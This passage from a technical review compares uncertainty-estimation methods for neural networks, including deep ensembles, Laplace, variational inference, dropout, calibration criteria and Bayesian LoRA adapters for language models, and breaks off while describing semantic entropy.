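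The results support the paper's second claim, that existing methods also capture only part of the variance, for some methods but not others. With 100 examples, retraining on 20 fresh data sets gave a reference variance of 0.041. The ensemble, bootstrap and dropout estimates were all below 0.01, but the Bayesian estimates were above the reference, at 0.079 for variational inference, 2.1 for HMC and 4.2 for Laplace. The paper describes all the methods as falling below the reference and advises users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but its averages for the Bayesian methods don't support this, at least with the settings used.

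Repeated measurements at the same input can expose the bias. If two measurements at $x=0.1$ differ by 0.01 but the network predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.7, most of the predicted noise is error. For images, several independent labels per picture serve as the repeated measurements.

### What mutual information still measures

Defenders of mutual information argue that it equals the expected shortfall of the averaged prediction, provided that the posterior accurately represents our beliefs and some setting of the weights is true. Jiménez and colleagues' example breaks that condition. If the prior allowed steep curves and inference were accurate, many of those curves would remain plausible after 18 points, and disagreement would be high on the left. But nobody can check from inside a model whether its prior and training have ruled out the truth. Rosso and colleagues concede the criticisms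 but defend the entropy split as tractable and useful for diagnosis across several tasks.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how much error an ensemble's disagreement misses. They measure disagreement by how much averaging the members' predictions lowers the loss, and compare it with the gap between a typical member's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. For eight versions of the 405-million-weight model Pythia, trained from different seeds, the gap was 0.254 nats per byte of text and disagreement was 0.030, or 12% of the gap. The members shared the other 88%, so adding more seeds would not reveal it.

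Across several families of models, the share was between about 5% and 15%. It depends on the lowest possible loss, which is unknown and has to be assumed. With the lowest value the researchers considered, Pythia's share falls from 12% to 9%. The share grew with model size because the error the models had in common shrank faster than their disagreement. Disagreement can therefore fall in large networks, as Kirsch observed, even while ensembles capture a larger part of what the models don't know.

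A small share can still be informative. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the gap at individual positions in a text, using a larger model in place of the truth. For the larger public models, disagreement ranked positions by this gap better than a single model's entropy did. A larger model of a similar kind may share some errors with the smaller ones, so the comparison isn't fully independent. On this evidence, disagreement is more reliable for ranking positions by the gap than for estimating the gap's size.

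### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a way to test the amount with ordinary labels. Take a classifier with two classes and collect all inputs for which the members give the same list of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$. Let $r$ be the fraction of these inputs that turn out positive. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, for every such group,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-r)^2=\mathrm{Var}_m[p_m]$$

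The ensemble passes if its members' average squared distance from the true frequency equals their variance. Suppose two members give 0.4 and 0.6. If half the inputs are positive, both quantities are 0.01. If 70% are positive, the average squared distance is 0.05 but the variance is still 0.01, so the ensemble fails.

The criterion tests only whether the average prediction, $\bar p$, equals $r$, because the left side always equals the variance plus $(\bar p-r)^2$ and the variance cancels. If half the inputs are positive, members that give 0.1 and 0.9 pass, and so do members that both give 0.5. Even a program that assigns every input the overall frequency of positives, with no disagreement among its predictions, is perfectly epistemically calibrated.

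Hoarau's criterion groups inputs more finely than ordinary calibration does. Suppose the members agree on 0.5 for some inputs and split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 for others, and the positive rates are 30% and 70%. If the groups are equally large, the model passes ordinary calibration at an average prediction of 0.5, because 50% of the inputs are positive overall. It fails Hoarau's criterion in both groups. He proves that in an epistemically calibrated model the spread carries no information about the label beyond the average prediction, so a failure can mean that the spread contains useful information that the average prediction lacks.

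Exact matches between lists of probabilities are rare, so the expected epistemic calibration error, the practical version of the test, groups similar lists. The lists can be grouped by clustering. Dividing each of ten members' probabilities into five intervals instead would create nearly ten million groups, most of them empty. In a test on CIFAR-10 that involved deciding whether a picture belonged to one given class, random forests did worst and Monte Carlo dropout was among the better methods. Dropout's good result is consistent with the algebra, because the criterion doesn't test the size of the spread, which for dropout depends heavily on a rate set by hand.

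Hoarau presents this as complementary to the bias argument. Jiménez and colleagues define bias at each input, while epistemic calibration averages over inputs that receive the same predictions. If half the inputs in a group are certain to be positive and half are certain to be negative, an ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 passes, even though it is wrong about every input. This is the same problem as with the steep curve, but the new criterion can't detect it here.

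### When the tests disagree

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scored several methods on CIFAR-10H, where many people labeled each photograph, and found that the best method depends on which of the usual tasks is used to compare them. It argues that researchers should first name the action that the estimate will inform. It proposes scoring an estimate by how well it identifies regret, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction for that input.

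Regret includes bias. On the left of the steep curve, regret is large but the ensemble's members disagree little, so the ensemble would do badly there even if it were good at detecting novel inputs. Measuring regret requires a simulated problem or several labels per input, and a taxi trip has only one duration.

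## Choose a method for the data and the shift at hand

Few analysts can run every method and every test, so most use published comparisons to narrow the choice. Their results are fairly consistent for networks trained from scratch on tens of thousands of examples, but much less so for fine-tuned networks or small data sets.

### Plenty of data, shifted inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained each method on ordinary data and tested it on increasingly altered inputs. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. In a data set of 37 million online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones. Their ensembles had ten members. The table shows medians over the altered test sets, and lower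 is better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, ECE | Adverts, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | not run | not run | 0.512 |
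| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score on all three tasks. Dropout on ImageNet improved calibration but gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network, and temperature scaling on the adverts was worse than no correction.

Even the ensemble was badly calibrated under heavy shift. Its ECE was above 0.110 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, while temperature scaling's was above 0.180 on a quarter of them. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten kinds of bacteria received a mixture of those ten and sixty unfamiliar kinds. The best method was correct on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

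Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did well only because it had more weights. Doubling the filters in a single CIFAR-10 network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption. Abe and colleagues later found a wider network that matched an ensemble of four, so the answer depends on the networks compared.

On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy when the images were unaltered but the best Brier score when they were strongly rotated or shifted. That advantage did not carry over to the larger tasks, so good results on digits are a poor reason to choose a method for photographs or text.

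The 2019 findings are partly out of date. Variational inference was hard to train on ImageNet-sized problems then, but newer optimisers such as IVON have made it practical. The 2019 networks also all started from random weights, whereas many people now fine-tune a pretrained network.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested fine-tuning on shifts that occur in practice. They used six data sets from WILDS, a collection built for this purpose. The tasks included recognising 182 animal species at new camera locations, classifying land use in satellite images from later years, and predicting the star ratings of product reviews by new reviewers. To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, they removed the absolute value from ECE:

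$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

The bins cancel in this sum, so the result is simply overall accuracy minus average confidence. A negative value means overconfidence.

For convolutional image networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than any method based on a single network, even though all members started from the same pretrained weights except in their last layers. Fine-tuned copies of one network can therefore vary enough to make an ensemble useful.

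Ensembles brought almost no benefit on the two text tasks, which used the small language model DistilBERT. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members stayed close to their shared starting point. Training length doesn't explain the difference from the image tasks, because the text models made 84,000 updates on one task, close to the 97,000 that the image models made on a comparable one. Because both text tasks used the same architecture, the failure may be specific to it.

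Bayes by Backprop, applied to the last layer, was among the most accurate methods on both text tasks, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was clearly more overconfident on the product reviews. IVON was less accurate than Bayes by Backprop on the reviews, although both use independent Gaussians for the weights. The last-layer Laplace approximation had the best calibration of the single-network methods on the wildlife photographs but lost accuracy on satellite and cell images.

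Because Laplace was already well calibrated on the wildlife photographs, an ensemble of Laplace models became the most underconfident method there.

A poor result under shift can also come from the network rather than the uncertainty method. Seligmann and colleagues gave less weight to CAMELYON17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, because they traced much of the drop in performance to batch normalisation. In such a case, replacing the normalisation layers may help more than adding ensemble members.

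### Plain or Bayesian members

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ensemble improves when its members are Bayesian, using image, text and molecular data. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members from these runs. They then gave every member its own distribution over the weights. One version used last-layer Laplace, and another used SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which keeps training at a constant learning rate, saves the weights along the way and fits a Gaussian to them.

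The results for CIFAR-100 show a typical pattern. Each cell gives NLL, then ECE.

| Members | Plain | With Laplace | With SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022, 0.066 | 0.997, 0.025 | 0.960, 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.885, 0.019 | 0.884, 0.032 | 0.863, 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.799, 0.034 | 0.813, 0.064 | 0.802, 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.755, 0.049 | 0.779, 0.082 | 0.772, 0.079 |

Both Bayesian versions improved a single network, but the plain ensemble had the better NLL with five or more members. Across all the data sets, plain ensembles ranked best on average at ten and twenty members.

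One possible explanation, which Jordahn and colleagues offer and the ECE figures suggest, is that Laplace and SWAG calibrate the individual members, and averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found this effect with temperature scaling. When Jordahn and colleagues shrank the members' Gaussians, the Bayesian ensembles almost always improved, while drawing more samples or weighting the members unequally made little difference. Fitting a temperature after averaging might also close part of the gap.

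Bayesian members were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even in large ensembles, but had a worse NLL on familiar ones. This fits the small gain that Eschenhagen and colleagues reported for ensembles with Laplace approximations. Contrary to the general pattern, dropout members beat plain ones at every ensemble size on the molecular data and on film-review sentences, possibly because they overfitted less.

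SWAG also uses a lot of memory. With the setting that Jordahn and colleagues used for most networks, each SWAG member stores about a hundred sets of weights, as many as a hundred plain members would. Last-layer Laplace needs far less extra memory, so it is the better choice for someone limited to one or two networks.

### Thirty to five hundred examples

All these studies trained on thousands of examples or more. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rankings hold for much smaller training sets. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression data sets, with training sets of 30, 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples where the data allowed. For each size they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each, and tested on the same held-out examples. The networks had two hidden layers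 of 64 units.

Their main metric is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(z)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and let $y$ be the actual outcome. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

A perfect and certain prediction has a CRPS of 0, and a single-number prediction has a CRPS equal to its absolute error. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes far less than NLL does. If the outcome is 2 units from the predicted mean, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has a CRPS of 1.45 and an NLL of 2.9. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises CRPS only to 1.94, but raises NLL to about 199. With small training sets, a few such predictions can determine how methods rank by NLL.

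On the synthetic data, the order of the two best-known methods changed between 30 and 50 examples. The table shows average CRPS.

| Training examples | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.310 | 0.277 | 0.261 | 0.247 | 0.216 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.162 |

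Zhan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores to test whether such differences were due to chance. In the model, each score is the sum of the method's long-run average, a shift shared by all methods trained on the same draw, and noise whose size depends on the method. They used the fitted model to compute the probability that dropout has a better long-run average than the ensemble.

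| Data set | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the building data, dropout was clearly best with 50 examples and the ensemble was clearly best with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble led at every size, and on the concrete data, no method was clearly best even with 200 examples. Any claim that one method is best for small data should therefore include the data set and its size.

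A method that is reliably better on average can still do worse on one data set. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, by 0.015. But the scores varied so much between draws that dropout would win only 72% of new experiments with one run of each method. Most published comparisons on small data are closer to that single experiment than to 50 repetitions.

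The gaps between dropout, ensembles and Bayes by Backprop were usually smaller than their lead over a single network. With 50 examples, all three beat the single network on all five data sets. On the building data with 200 examples, where the order reversed, the ensemble scored 0.090, dropout 0.095 and the single network 0.135.

However, the single network was a weak baseline. Its predicted variance had collapsed, so its 90% intervals had almost no width and contained almost none of the outcomes. If the ensemble's members had the same fault, the ensemble's intervals came almost entirely from disagreement among them. This would explain why those intervals contained only 58% of the outcomes on the synthetic data at 50 examples and 56% at 500, while dropout's coverage rose from 69% to 84%. On the robot-arm data, the ensemble's CRPS got worse, from 0.466 to 0.537, as the training set grew from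 100 to 500 examples, and the single network's score was also worse at 500 than at 200. This suggests that training was unstable, so some of dropout's lead may reflect faulty ensemble members that early stopping or a check of each member's loss would have caught.

The conformal results are also puzzling because, despite the coverage guarantee, the 90% intervals' coverage on the concrete data fell from 93% at 30 examples to 59% at 500. With 100 calibration examples, chance can't explain a shortfall that large over 50 draws. The test examples may have differed systematically from the training pool, or the implementation may have had an error. Zhan and colleagues treat the result as evidence that coverage varies between data sets.

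The study covers regression with small networks, not classification or larger architectures. Its rankings also depend on the metric, and the methods often ranked differently under CRPS than under the interval score, which combines the width and coverage of intervals. Five data sets are still enough to show that the order of the methods can reverse, and this central finding doesn't require any particular ranking to carry over to other problems.

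### Rocks on Mars and atoms in crystals

Two studies with scarce scientific data favour ensembles, but neither tested dropout. *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Bayesian Neural Networks in a Real-world Application* (Hinds, Koermer and colleagues, 2025) concerns an instrument on the Mars rover Curiosity that fires a laser at a rock and records the spectrum of light from the resulting plasma. A convolutional network uses the spectrum to predict how much of each of nine oxides the rock contains. The training data covered 375 rock and soil samples measured on Earth, with about 225 spectra each.

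| Method | RMSE (percentage points) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage for potassium oxide | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1.82 | 99% | 98% | 5.56 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.92 | 96% | 87% | 6.18 |
| Variational inference | 2.17 | 95% | 80% | 6.70 |

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to how far the true value lies outside it, so a lower score is better. The ensemble's intervals were wider than necessary, but the other methods' narrower intervals missed too many potassium values. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty also tracked its errors better than variational inference's did.

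On 253 spectra from Mars, the epistemic share of variance generally rose more for the ensemble than for variational inference, and it stayed close to zero for Laplace. Nobody knows the true composition of most of those rocks, so the test shows that the ensemble responded to the shift but not whether the response was the right size.

Training and tuning affected all three methods. Hinds and colleagues trained 30 networks and kept only 11, because the rest predicted the same value for every rock. For Laplace, they used a diagonal approximation in the last layer and reported numerical problems with the curvature that they couldn't fix. If they counted repeated spectra of one rock as independent examples, that alone would make the Gaussian too narrow. Variational inference was sensitive to its prior and to the weight of the KL term. The study is therefore better evidence that ensembles work with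 little tuning than that the other methods can't work on such data.

In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) studied interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces between them. Each training example requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, so data are limited. They trained networks with 2,642 weights on 6,330 structures of titanium dioxide, and again on only 1,265. They compared an ensemble of five networks with a mean-field variational network and a "radial" one, in which a single random number sets how far all the weights move together.

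| Energy predictions | Ensemble | Mean-field | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 6,330 structures (meV per atom) | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Average error, 1,265 structures | 35 | 54 | 77 |
| RMSE, 1,265 structures | 291 | 259 | 466 |
| NLL, 1,265 structures | −3.3 | −0.5 | 58 |
| Calibration error, 1,265 structures | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty and error, 1,265 structures | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

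With the smaller training set, the radial network had the best calibration error, so anyone selecting a method by that metric alone would have chosen it. It also had by far the worst NLL. Its intervals had about the right coverage overall, but its predictions for a few structures were very confident and badly wrong.

Farris and colleagues recommend variational networks when data are scarce or chemically diverse. These networks had a lower RMSE than the ensemble for forces with the smaller training set and for energies on a set of 7,165 small organic molecules, although the ensemble had the lower average error in both cases. RMSE gives large errors more weight, so the variational networks seem to have made fewer extreme errors but been slightly less accurate on a typical structure. That may be preferable in simulations that a single very inaccurate force can ruin.

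Although the ensemble required five training runs, training it on the full data took only 1.3 hours, compared with 1.2 for the mean-field network and 0.9 for the radial one. The ensemble predicted the test set in 0.03 seconds. The two variational networks took 0.64 and 0.71 seconds respectively, because they averaged 20 samples for each prediction.

### A working choice

When data is ample and the network is trained from scratch, the evidence supports using an ensemble of about five plain networks, with one temperature fitted after averaging their predictions. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit of fifty.

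With a fine-tuned language model, the analyst can first train two or three ensemble members and check how often they disagree. If they rarely disagree, adding more members will help little, and a variational last layer is worth trying for accuracy. If she can't retrain the model, she can try temperature scaling first and then last-layer Laplace, although neither reliably detects unfamiliar inputs. The best score also depends on the task, as Mucsányi and colleagues showed in their ImageNet benchmark.

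With a few hundred examples or fewer, training is quick enough to compare several methods directly. The analyst can split the data many times, train every method on the same splits and measure the difference between methods on each one. The training parts should be nearly as large as the full data set, since a ranking at 30 examples may not hold at 50. Because the splits share most of their examples, the spread of the differences understates the real uncertainty. If no method wins consistently, she can choose by compute and ease of training. She should also check coverage separately. With fewer than nine held-out examples, a 90% conformal interval has to be infinite to keep its guarantee.

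The table measures costs against training one network once and running it once per input.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Retraining needed | Strength under shift | Evidence with few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Seconds, plus held-out labels | 1 pass | No | Helps with mild shift, can do harm under strong shift | Not tested in these small-data studies |
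| Split conformal prediction | Seconds, plus held-out labels | 1 pass | No | Guarantee no longer holds | Coverage near 90% on three of five data sets, as low as 59% on another |
| Last-layer Laplace | About one pass through the data | Little more than 1 pass | No | Varies widely between tasks | Almost no epistemic uncertainty on the rover data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | Often 50 passes or more | Only if the network had no dropout | Usually behind ensembles, ahead of temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 | Often the best in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but not on yacht hulls |
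| SWAG | 1 run, then further training | Many passes and much memory | Continued training | Good on images, especially in ensembles | Up to 42% of runs failed with 30 examples |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1 run, often a longer one | Often 20 passes or more | Yes | Accurate on fine-tuned text models, but not better calibrated | Competitive in Zhan and colleagues' tests, mostly behind ensembles in the two scientific studies |
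| Deep ensemble of five | 5 runs | 5 passes | Yes | Best overall for image networks, no clear gain for fine-tuned DistilBERT | Best overall in the two scientific studies, mixed in Zhan and colleagues' tests |

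## Apply the methods to large language models

A developer pretrains a large language model once, on a vast collection of text, and few people could afford to repeat that run four more times to build an ensemble. Most analysts start from a model someone else trained and can't see its training data. A language model also writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so two outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer.

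Researchers use "uncertainty" for three different quantities in large language models. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" The first quantity is spread over weights, which means that several plausible settings of the weights give "Canberra" different probabilities. The second is spread over sampled answers, which needs only one setting of the weights. The program picks each token at random from the model's predictive distribution, so ten runs might produce "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times. The third is stated confidence, which is part of the generated text, such as "I am 90% sure".

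Variation in a model's sampled answers, differences between plausible settings of its weights, and the confidence it states in text don't always match. If every plausible setting gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% as the capital of Australia, the sampled answers vary even though the probabilities are the same across settings. If every setting gives Sydney 99%, both kinds of variation are close to zero, but the answer is wrong. The text could include "90% sure" in either case.

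### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this cheaply by keeping each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Together, $B$ and $A$ are called the adapter. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter with $r=8$ has 65,536. An ordinary adapter is still a point estimate, but it is small enough to apply the methods from the earlier sections.

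*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) fits a Laplace approximation to a trained adapter of about 6 million weights. It argues that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining, where data are plentiful and the models are fairly well calibrated. *BLoB* (2024) instead uses variational inference during fine-tuning. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $A$, as Bayes by Backprop does, and keeps a point estimate of $B$.

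A third approach, *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), it uses a binary search to look for the most noise that keeps performance on a set of familiar examples within a chosen tolerance. The size of the resulting uncertainty therefore depends partly on that tolerance.

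Sampling also works on adapters. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, found that mini-batch gradients in LoRA fine-tuning occasionally have huge errors, which standard convergence proofs for Langevin dynamics assume don't occur. Their sampler takes the geometric median of three gradient estimates and limits how far a fourth can move the result from that median. It matched or beat leading adapter methods in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The paper also gives a convergence guarantee, but the measure of convergence it uses can look good even if the sampler gives well-separated regions of the posterior the wrong weights.

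The simplest option is an ensemble of several adapters trained from different random seeds on one frozen base model. LoRA normally initializes $B$ to zero, so every member starts out identical to the pretrained model in its outputs. The members differ only because of the random initialization of $A$ and the order of the training examples. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies the entropy split to the next-token probabilities of such adapters to measure how much they disagree at each position of a text.

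Most tokens in computer code are brackets, indentation and keywords, on which the adapters trivially agree. In prose, the adapters may disagree about wording but agree about the answer. Most comparisons avoid these problems by using multiple-choice questions, where the output is a single letter and the usual metrics apply.

### Bayesian-LoRA and its rivals

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the two factors, $A$ and $B$, a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main experiments. A learned transformation reshapes this matrix and expands it into the full factor, with some added noise. Fine-tuning maximises an evidence lower bound, so the method learns the distribution and the task together.

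They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on six sets of commonsense questions. The table shows results for the smaller version of WinoGrande, whose questions each have two possible answers. Times are multiples of plain LoRA's, with BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA using four samples per prediction.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
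| Plain LoRA with weight decay | 68.0% | 30.8% | 2.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 12.8% | 0.68 | – | – |
| Laplace on all adapter layers | 66.9% | 7.8% | 0.66 | 1.12 | 4.36 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 9.4% | 0.63 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 4.9% | 0.79 | 1.23 | 2.79 |

Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE in this test, but the other three corrections had a lower NLL. Always giving both options 50% results in an NLL of 0.69, so Bayesian-LoRA's 0.79 is poor if Lin and colleagues computed it over the two options. A few very confident mistakes could cause a high NLL despite the low ECE.

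Of the six tasks, Bayesian-LoRA had the best accuracy on five, the best NLL on four, and the best ECE on only two. On a set of harder science questions, temperature scaling halved its ECE, with 4.6% against 9.2%.

The calibration results under shift were more favourable, though still mixed. Lin and colleagues trained on elementary science questions and tested on other subjects. On law questions, ECE was 35% for plain LoRA, 23% for temperature scaling, 24% for Laplace and 16.5% for Bayesian-LoRA. On engineering questions, Laplace had the lowest ECE, at 13%, compared with 20% for Bayesian-LoRA. On mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model with 30 billion weights, Bayesian-LoRA lowered calibration error from 9.0% to 6.3% without changing accuracy.

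The 23% increase in training time is small compared with an ensemble of three adapters, which triples training time. Prediction takes more time than training when the model answers many questions. Using the average adapter brings prediction time back to that of plain LoRA, but it gives only one prediction, so there is no spread to measure.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method that randomly switches off whole columns of $B$, together with the matching rows of $A$, and learns how often to do so. It needs only 520 extra parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's comparison on the same WinoGrande task includes a proper adapter ensemble.

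| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 77.9% | 17.0% | 0.88 |
| Adapter ensemble | 78.8% | 14.7% | 0.75 |
| Laplace | 76.1% | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| BLoB | 77.3% | 8.8% | 0.58 |
| Random switching | 77.4% | 7.8% | 0.58 |

The ensemble was the most accurate but remained badly overconfident. Its members presumably shared most of their overconfidence, and averaging can't remove the shared part. Fitting a temperature after averaging might remove it, but the comparison didn't test this.

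Samplawski and colleagues tested most of these methods, though not Bayesian-LoRA, on the Qwen3 family and had doubts about the usual benchmarks. On one popular set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. The adapter had little to learn, so the methods mainly adjusted the confidence of answers the model could already produce. On another set where fine-tuning also added little, plain LoRA with temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size.

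The Bayesian methods helped more when data were scarce. They had better uncertainty metrics than plain LoRA with the smallest WinoGrande training sets, but all methods were about equal with the largest. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly used each method's uncertainty to choose ten new examples to label. Every Bayesian method except Laplace then achieved a better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that varies only $r$ numbers per layer, performed best. The researchers recommend collecting validation data and fitting a temperature if the main goal is a calibrated classifier.

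### What the adapter leaves out

A distribution over the adapter treats everything the model learned in pretraining as known. In the two-weight model, suppose pretraining left the weights at $(3,0)$ and the adapter can only add the same number to both. Fine-tuning on the example at $(1,1)$ with target 2 gives $(2.5,-0.5)$. The difference between the weights is 3 for every possible adapter, so the prediction at $(1,-1)$ is 3 with a standard deviation of zero. Yet the weights $(1,1)$ fit the example just as well and predict 0 at $(1,-1)$.

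Real adapters leave out most directions in the same way. In BLoB, the sampled weights of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with $r=8$ can vary in 32,768 independent directions out of 16.8 million, or 0.2%. Layers without an adapter don't vary at all. If a model learned something false about Australia in pretraining, adapters trained on pronoun puzzles will probably all reproduce it. The missing directions may also explain why Rosso and colleagues saw no change in a fine-tuned model's Laplace uncertainty as they added fine-tuning data.

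### Uncertainty from the gradient

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, propose an estimate that covers all the weights and needs no training data. Let $p$ be the probability of an answer and $g$ its gradient with respect to the weights. Replacing the model by its tangent, as in the Laplace approximation, gives

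$$\mathrm{Var}[p]\approx g^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,g\approx\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The second step assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. The unknown factor $\sigma^2$ is the same for every question, so the squared length of the gradient is enough to rank a model's answers. For a longer answer, the researchers use the average of its token probabilities as $p$. Their aleatoric estimate for a single token is $p(1-p)$. For a longer answer, they calculate this value for each token and take the average.

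The assumption is strong. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the prediction is the input, so its squared length is 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, but the exact variances are 0.01 and 2. Grünefeld and colleagues reply that large networks have so many undetermined directions that the prior, which treats all weights alike, dominates the posterior. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because without the training data an analyst has to estimate the curvature from other text. When they did this with newsgroup posts on one group of topics, the estimate was too low on those same topics.

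On six synthetic classification problems, the rank correlation between this estimate and the variance from HMC ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On a nonlinear regression problem it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation. As the networks grew, the correlation first fell and then recovered, reaching 0.87 at about a million weights. The language models in the study have thousands of times as many weights, too many for anyone to run HMC on them.

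The researchers then tested how well several scores separate four language models' right answers from their wrong ones. TriviaQA contains factual questions, while TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The score P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

| Score | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
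| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate scored best on TruthfulQA, but its AUROC of 0.63 is still weak. The method runs at 46 to 107 times the speed of the sampling methods, but the researchers don't consider it reliable enough to judge individual answers.

On TriviaQA, the epistemic estimate was close to chance at detecting wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors need not coincide with disagreement among plausible weights. The formula partly explains the result. For the same spread in the logits, it gives an answer with a probability of 99% a variance about 640 times smaller than one with 50%, whether the answer is true or false.

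A better approximation to the posterior wouldn't necessarily help detect mistakes that are common in the training text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. If most pages that mention a supposed fact repeat the same mistake, a good model of those pages gives the mistake a high probability, and more such pages make the posterior narrower. Even the exact posterior over all the weights would show little epistemic uncertainty, because it concerns what people write, not whether they are right. The estimate may work better on TruthfulQA because many of its misconceptions appear in the training text alongside their corrections, so more than one answer is plausible.

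### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures the spread of sampled answers after grouping those that mean the same. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Ask the same question $K$ times, sampling a new answer each time.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second model trained for such comparisons.
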